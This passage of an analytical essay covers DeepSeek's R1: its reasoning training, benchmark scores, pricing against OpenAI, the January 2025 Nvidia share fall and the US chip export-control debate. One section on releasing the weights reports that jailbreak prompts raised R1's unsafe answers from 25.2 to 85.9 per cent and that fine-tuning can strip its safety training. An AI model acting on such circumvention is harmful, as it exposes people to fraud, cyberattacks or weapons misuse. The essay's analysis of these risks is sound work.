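In the same note, AINews muddled the most interesting finding by reporting a lower limit of 1.5 billion parameters to "the distillation effect". TinyZero involved no distillation, so the limit applies to reinforcement learning on these two number tasks. DeepSeek disclosed in the revised paper that its early attempts at reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and that the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. This is compatible with TinyZero's success at 3 billion parameters,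 because its two tasks are easier than competition mathematics.

Around 25 January, Wang, posting on Hacker News as swyx, predicted that R1 distillations would arrive "every few days" because anyone could improve "any base model" for under $400 in under 48 hours. He cited the Sky-T1 recipe, which his own newsletter had just reported cost $450, a trivial difference. His claim about "any base model" is weaker, though DeepSeek's six distillations, two of them on Llama, give it some support. Interconnects also expected a "flood" of reasoning datasets.

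Wang also listed three "independent repros" of R1, though nobody outside DeepSeek had reproduced R1 itself at that point. One was TinyZero, and another came from a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The third was a post by Clément Delangue, head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, announcing a plan to reproduce R1. One user asked whether it was circular to start from R1's outputs, and another explained that the team would distil R1 first and then try to recreate its training.

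### How good was R1, and where did the reasoning come from?

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored very close to o1 on mathematics and contest programming. It was further behind on factual recall, scoring 30.1 per cent against o1's 47.0 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

R1 did less well on ARC-AGI-1, an outside test maintained by the ARC Prize Foundation. In each of its visual puzzles, the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports scores of 15.8 per cent for R1 and 14 per cent for R1-Zero. OpenAI's o1 scored 20.5 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 35 per cent at its highest, while GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent. On this evidence, "o1-level" is a fair description of R1 only if it means o1 at its lowest setting. R1 was much cheaper, at about 6 cents a puzzle, compared with 43 cents for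 o1 at its lowest setting and $1.31 at its highest.

ARC Prize thought R1-Zero was the more important model. It came within two points of R1 despite being trained without examples to imitate, and ARC Prize saw almost none of the incoherence that DeepSeek had reported. If that holds up, ARC Prize argued, developers may not need people to write out the reasoning, though only in subjects where a program can check the answers.

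It is harder to say whether reinforcement learning taught V3-Base to reason at all. DeepSeek emphasized an "aha moment", when a half-trained R1-Zero broke off a solution, wrote "Wait, wait" and started again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, was unimpressed, since V3-Base had been trained on countless examples of people solving problems that way. DeepSeek's account in the revised paper supports him. V3-Base's training data in mathematics and code included a great deal of written-out reasoning, enough for the model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and strengthen.

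That fits how GRPO works. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, the model learns nothing about correctness from it, so it must first be able to find a correct answer by chance. DeepSeek's failures with smaller models also suggest this, and the company concluded from them that the method depends heavily on the base model's capacity. But over thousands of steps, the model can become able to solve questions it couldn't solve at the start, so some real learning is possible.

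DeepSeek has one good piece of evidence on its side. It applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model dating from August 2024, the month before OpenAI released o1, so the model could not have picked up o1's style from the web. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary version. But the model's earlier training data already included human solutions, and DeepSeek writes in the revised paper that base models already hold "substantial potential" for reasoning. On balance, reinforcement learning seems to have brought out the reasoning ability rather than created it. The gain still matters to anyone using the model, since V3-Base solved about one AIME problem in six at the start of training and R1-Zero solved nearly four in five at the end.

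### The safety of releasing the weights

AINews did not discuss whether releasing R1's weights was safe. The opening notes of its issues on R1, Bespoke-Stratos and TinyZero treat openness only as good news, as does Wang's comment. The safety question may have seemed irrelevant to engineers choosing a model, but other people were arguing about it that same week.

Mowshowitz set out the case against releasing model weights. A developer can't recall weights once they are public, and others can easily remove the model's safety training. They can also add reasoning to a base model. He put the cost of getting from V3 to R1 at perhaps $2–3 million, and concluded that publishing a base model in effect publishes the reasoning version too. He expected some users to apply it to fraud, cyberattacks or weapons, and a few to tell it to seize power for the fun of it. He thought the only protection was that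 R1 wasn't capable enough to do the worst of these things, and he didn't expect that to last. He guessed that the world would probably cope with R1 itself.

His premises have held up well. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 for the step from V3 to R1 strengthens his point about cost, and the revised paper concedes that further fine-tuning could undo the model's protections. It also reports that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, raised the share of unsafe answers from R1 from 25.2 to 85.9 per cent. With DeepSeek's separate filtering system switched on, the share of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts was only 4.3 per cent, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to install the filter.

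ARC Prize, by contrast, called R1's openness "a great thing for the world". Openness helped its own research, since two companies hosted R1-Zero so that ARC Prize could test it, while it had to speculate about how o1 and o3 worked. Open weights also let a business use R1 without sending its data to DeepSeek. Mowshowitz himself granted several of the benefits of openness, and he particularly enjoyed being able to read R1's chain of thought, since OpenAI had hidden o1's.

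These benefits were already real in January 2025, while the worst dangers depended on models that did not yet exist. This supports releasing R1, but not every stronger model after it. Withholding the weights would also have prevented less copying than either side tended to assume, because TinyZero needed only DeepSeek's published method and Bespoke Labs needed only R1's written answers, which DeepSeek was already selling.

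## Prices, the market fall of 27 January 2025 and US chip export controls

On 24 January 2025, four days after R1 came out, Latent Space published a post about the price war with the subtitle "Reasoning is less of a moat than anyone thought". A moat is whatever stops competitors from taking a company's customers. OpenAI had sold the first well-known reasoning model and charged a high price for it. Latent Space argued that price pressure had now forced OpenAI to offer its next reasoning model, o3-mini, for free.

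### R1's prices against o1's

AINews listed the prices on the day of R1's release and called the model "27x-50x cheaper than o1". Companies charge developers separately for input, the text they send, and output, the text the model writes. Cached input, where the start of a prompt repeats one the company has recently processed, costs less because the company can reuse the stored keys and values. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, 27 times the $2.19 DeepSeek charged for R1. New input cost $15 against $0.55, also a factor of 27, and cached input cost $7.50 against $0.14, a factor of 54.

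How much a customer saved by using R1 instead of o1 depended on the mix of cached input, new input and output. A request with 8,000 tokens of cached input, 2,000 of new input and 2,000 of output would cost 21 cents with o1 and about two-thirds of a cent with R1, a ratio of 32 to 1. Reasoning models produce long chains of thought, which companies bill as output, so for most hard problems the ratio would be close to 27 to 1.

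That calculation holds only if both models write equally long answers, and they don't. On ARC Prize's visual puzzles, o1 cost about 7 times as much as R1 at o1's lowest effort setting and 22 times as much at its highest. R1 was still far cheaper, but a business that budgeted for a 27-fold saving could have saved less than it expected.

Some Reddit users suspected that DeepSeek was selling at a loss or receiving government subsidies, according to the machine-written recap in the AINews issue on the market fall. Their only evidence was the price. Whether they were right hardly mattered to OpenAI in the short run, since its customers could pay DeepSeek's price either way.

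### Why Latent Space expected a price war

Latent Space based its argument on the price–intelligence frontier, which it called "both closely watched and predictive". A model that falls off the frontier should soon become cheaper, because developers can easily switch to a better offer. Its example was Google's price cut for Gemini Pro in September 2024. This is only one case, and the argument doesn't specify when the next cut will happen.

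Wang estimated both the missing prices and the missing "alos" for the chart. "Alos" is presumably a misprint for Elo ratings, which rank models by how often people prefer their answers. Two models in the post's headline had no public price that day, because OpenAI had not released o3-mini and Google was offering Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking free without saying what it would later charge. If the chart included them, their positions were partly Wang's guesses. The argument doesn't depend on those guesses, because the prices of R1 and o1 were public and very far apart.

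Latent Space thought the pressure was "EVEN MORE intense" on small reasoning models than on large ones. DeepSeek had already announced R1's performance in November, so Latent Space found something else in the R1 paper more surprising. The rest of the post is for paying subscribers, but the section heading, "The Incredible Deflationary Impact of Reasoning Distillation", indicates that it meant distillation and its effect on prices. DeepSeek said its distilled models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters matched o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, and anyone could download and run them on their own machines.

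### Did the forecast come true?

After R1's release, OpenAI announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. Latent Space was explaining this already public decision under the headline "Why o3-mini *had* to be free". It also predicted that competition would push down the price of reasoning models more generally.

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, four days after the market fall, and AI News' *o3-mini launches, OpenAI on "wrong side of history"* (2025) reported a 63 per cent cut in "o1-mini and o3-mini prices" as part of the company's response to R1. The o1-mini cut is better evidence that prices fell, because customers had been paying the old price for that model. OpenAI's running costs are unlikely to have dropped by almost two-thirds that month, so most of the cut probably came out of its margin.

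Latent Space's claim that DeepSeek forced OpenAI to make o3-mini free is harder to establish. AI News noted that OpenAI had planned to release the model "even before the DeepSeek r1 drama". OpenAI announced free access only after R1 appeared, which fits the claim but doesn't prove it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did credit R1 with changing his mind about showing users a more detailed version of its models' reasoning, which he said OpenAI would do. He also conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

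OpenAI didn't match DeepSeek's prices. Developers paid twice as much for o3-mini as for R1 on output and uncached input, and almost four times as much on cached input.

By 2026 the leading Chinese models had become more expensive. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million input tokens for V4-Pro, according to daily.dev's *Three reasons why DeepSeek's new model V4 matters*. That was about three times R1's launch price. Constellation Research's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3* gives the prices of the largest Chinese open model, released in July 2026. The last column of the table below shows the cost of the request described earlier.

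| Model | Cached input, per million tokens | New input | Output | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, January 2025 | $7.50 | $15.00 | $60.00 | 21 cents |
| R1, January 2025 | $0.14 | $0.55 | $2.19 | 0.7 cents |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | $0.55 | $1.10 | $4.40 | 1.5 cents |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | $0.30 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 3.8 cents |

Kimi K3 costs nearly six times as much as R1 for the same request, though less than o1 did. This doesn't contradict Latent Space, which was writing about the price of a given level of ability, because K3 is much more capable than R1. But R1's low price did not mean that Chinese labs would always charge so little.

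### 27 January

DeepSeek's chatbot became the top free app in the US App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent, wiping out close to $600 billion of its value, which the German broadcaster DW called the biggest one-day loss for any company in US history. Fortune (2025) reported around midday that the Nasdaq index was down more than 3 per cent. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were also falling, while Meta was up.

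AINews led that day's issue with the news but said little about it. In the opening note, AINews said that it tries to stay technical and that mainstream news is only rarely "so significant that it gets through". It called much of the discussion "very unhelpful" and described its own coverage as mostly reporting "the cultural moment". Engineers were talking more, though, and the software collected 11,316 Discord messages for that issue, compared with 8,019 for the issue on R1's release. Both issues covered a weekend and the following Monday.

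The note contains no opinion on whether the fall in Nvidia's shares was justified. According to the machine-written recap below it, Wang advised against betting on a fall in the shares because DeepSeek's advances would increase demand for computing instead of reducing it. Another user in the recap suggested shorting strategies, also because of DeepSeek's effect on the economics of computing. If the recap is accurate, Wang was making the familiar economic argument that when something gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that total spending rises. Reasoning models made this more plausible for AI because they use more computation on every question.

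The day before the fall, the Latent Space podcast released its interview with the chatbot company Chai Research and called the company a "Western DeepSeek", a compliment to a small company that gets a lot out of limited resources. This minor example shows that DeepSeek was already a standard of comparison for Wang's audience before most investors had reacted to it.

### Why did investors take so long?

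The timing of the fall is odd, because DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier, on 26 December, and had released R1 on 20 January. US markets then traded for four days without a comparable fall.

One explanation is that the cost figure became alarming only when people attached it to R1. In December, the $5.6 million figure referred to V3, a good general-purpose model. By late January, reporters were giving it as the price of a chatbot that matched the best American systems. Fortune wrote that DeepSeek had spent only that much "developing its model", and TheWrap wrote in *DeepSeek Surges on App Store* that DeepSeek's "recent breakthroughs" had cost less than $6 million. Both descriptions are much too broad, because the figure covered only V3's final training run.

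The app's popularity is another possible explanation. Few investors read technical reports, but anyone can see an App Store ranking, and over the weekend the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described DeepSeek as AI's "sputnik moment". AI News' *not much happened today* (2025) summarised a related suggestion from the researcher Tanishq Mathew Abraham, that the public was shocked because most people had used only the free version of ChatGPT and had never seen a reasoning model, so they credited DeepSeek with the whole advance.

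Some Reddit users speculated that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had influenced the fall in Nvidia's share price. The fund could have profited by betting against Nvidia, but the recap gives no evidence that it did.

The first two explanations complement each other. The app drew people's attention, and they then found a striking number quoted without its caveats. Neither explanation shows that investors had correctly estimated how many chips the world would need. A chatbot needs more chips as it becomes more popular. Nvidia's shares also regained about 8 per cent the next day, leaving them roughly 10 per cent below their price before the fall.

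### What Wang said about Chinese labs

Wang's clearest statement on Chinese competition predates both V3 and R1. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), he called DeepSeek "surprisingly good". He said that DeepSeek, Alibaba and the lab behind the Yi models had secured their chips and their reputations, and that he considered all of them "on par with the major US ones". The transcript came out in August 2024, but the conversation must have taken place before Meta released Llama 3 that April, because Fanelli spoke of the model as still to come.

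That judgement was perceptive for early 2024, but in the same conversation Wang said that no open model came close to the original GPT-4 and that "the gap is widening". He also thought the work of Chinese companies looked "more incremental" than what the big labs were likely to do. He was right about DeepSeek's quality, but the release of R1 within a year showed that he was wrong about the gap.

The remarks on export controls in that conversation came from Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk, who suggested that China might become a nation of "GPU poors" by 2026 or 2027 if the controls worked as the Biden administration hoped. Wang replied by talking about how secretive the big labs had become. Fanelli came closer to the subject, saying that someone who stole GPT-4 could perhaps serve only 30,000 to 50,000 customers because there weren't enough processors to buy.

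AI News, in its issue on V3, called the H800 a "nerfed" H100, gamers' slang for something deliberately weakened. The term describes the chip and doesn't express a view on policy. Latent Space came closest to an opinion in April 2026, when *DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6T-A49B) and Flash (284B-A13B), Base and Instruct* (2026) described DeepSeek as weaning itself off export-controlled Nvidia chips and called this "an important milestone for Chinese total independence". AINews treated the controls as a reason for DeepSeek's choice of chips but did not say whether the United States should keep them. The passage is also unsigned, so it gives no basis for attributing a position on the controls to Wang.

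### Did V3 show that the controls had failed?

Many people drew that conclusion in January 2025. TheWrap praised DeepSeek's "ability to navigate around chip restrictions". Some critics went further and argued that the controls had helped by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. V3 gives this argument some support, because DeepSeek put great effort into hiding the delays caused by the H800's slow links and would have had less reason to do so with unrestricted chips.

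Defenders of the controls included analysts at ChinaTalk and the research institute RAND, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had a commercial interest because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but that doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound.

Their simplest point is that Nvidia sold the H800 legally, because its slower links kept it within the October 2022 rules. The United States closed that gap a year later. V3 therefore shows that the first version of the rules was badly designed, but it is much weaker evidence about the stricter version.

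They also argue that the controls take time to have an effect. Chips last for years, so a company can keep training on those it bought before a ban. The effect should grow as American labs move to newer chips that Chinese labs can't buy. Schneider's date of 2026 or 2027 also implies a delay.

Finally, they hold that computing power still limited DeepSeek. V3's final training run used 2,048 chips, and no plausible export rule could keep so few out of a country as large as China. But a lab also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. DeepSeek's total stock was in dispute at the time. Alexandr Wang (not Shawn Wang), who then ran the data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had at least 50,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia could not legally sell to China. A recap in AI News gave a similar total but described it as a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. Alexandr Wang's claim implies smuggling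 on a huge scale, whereas DeepSeek could have bought most of a mixed stock legally.

The defenders of export controls had the stronger argument in January 2025, because one model trained on legal chips was not enough to show that a ban on those chips had failed. But their argument about delay also had a weakness, because it could not be tested until later.

### The evidence from 2026

DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, shows signs of a chip shortage. In a report translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the Chinese news outlet 36Kr attributed the model's late release partly to moving the training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. It also reported a serious training failure in mid-2025. Latent Space judged V4 to be about as good as GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6 but "no longer the benchmarks leader". AINews put the supply of Ascend chips at a quarter of the supply of H100s.

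The size of the training run is also consistent with a shortage. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained the V4 family on 32 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. This is slightly less than three times the total for V3, which came out sixteen months earlier. DeepSeek may have had other reasons for keeping the run to that size, so this is only suggestive.

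Accounts differ on how much DeepSeek relied on Huawei. In January 2025, a Reddit post reported that DeepSeek was running R1 on Huawei's 910C chip, but some commenters doubted it, and the models listed in Huawei's cloud seem to have been the small distillations. For V4, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors in training. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, say only that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference (running the finished model) on Ascend. Inference is easier than training, which must keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. The safest conclusion is that V4 runs on Huawei's chips and that DeepSeek did at least some of its training work on them.

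Investors seem to have noticed the change of supplier. V4 caused no panic in the United States, but shares in SMIC, which makes the Ascend chips, rose 10 per cent in Hong Kong. This supports a long-standing objection to the controls, that they create a protected market for Nvidia's Chinese competitors. V4 also supports the claim about efficiency. With a million tokens in memory, it needs 27 per cent of the computation and 10 per cent of the KV cache that DeepSeek's V3.2 needed. However, DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs, which have more chips, can use them too.

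The strongest evidence against the controls comes from another company, Moonshot AI, which announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported alarm in Washington and Silicon Valley. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the gap between American and Chinese models, or between closed and open ones, had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. If the controls were meant to widen the American lead by 2026, they had not done so.

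The export controls may still have kept the US lead from disappearing, and nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be with unlimited Nvidia chips. The gap between the best models also doesn't measure how many people each country's companies can serve, which was Fanelli's point about a stolen GPT-4. Experts were still arguing in 2026 about whether the controls worked. The Council on Foreign Relations released one podcast episode titled *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* and another, with Schneider as the guest, titled *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*.
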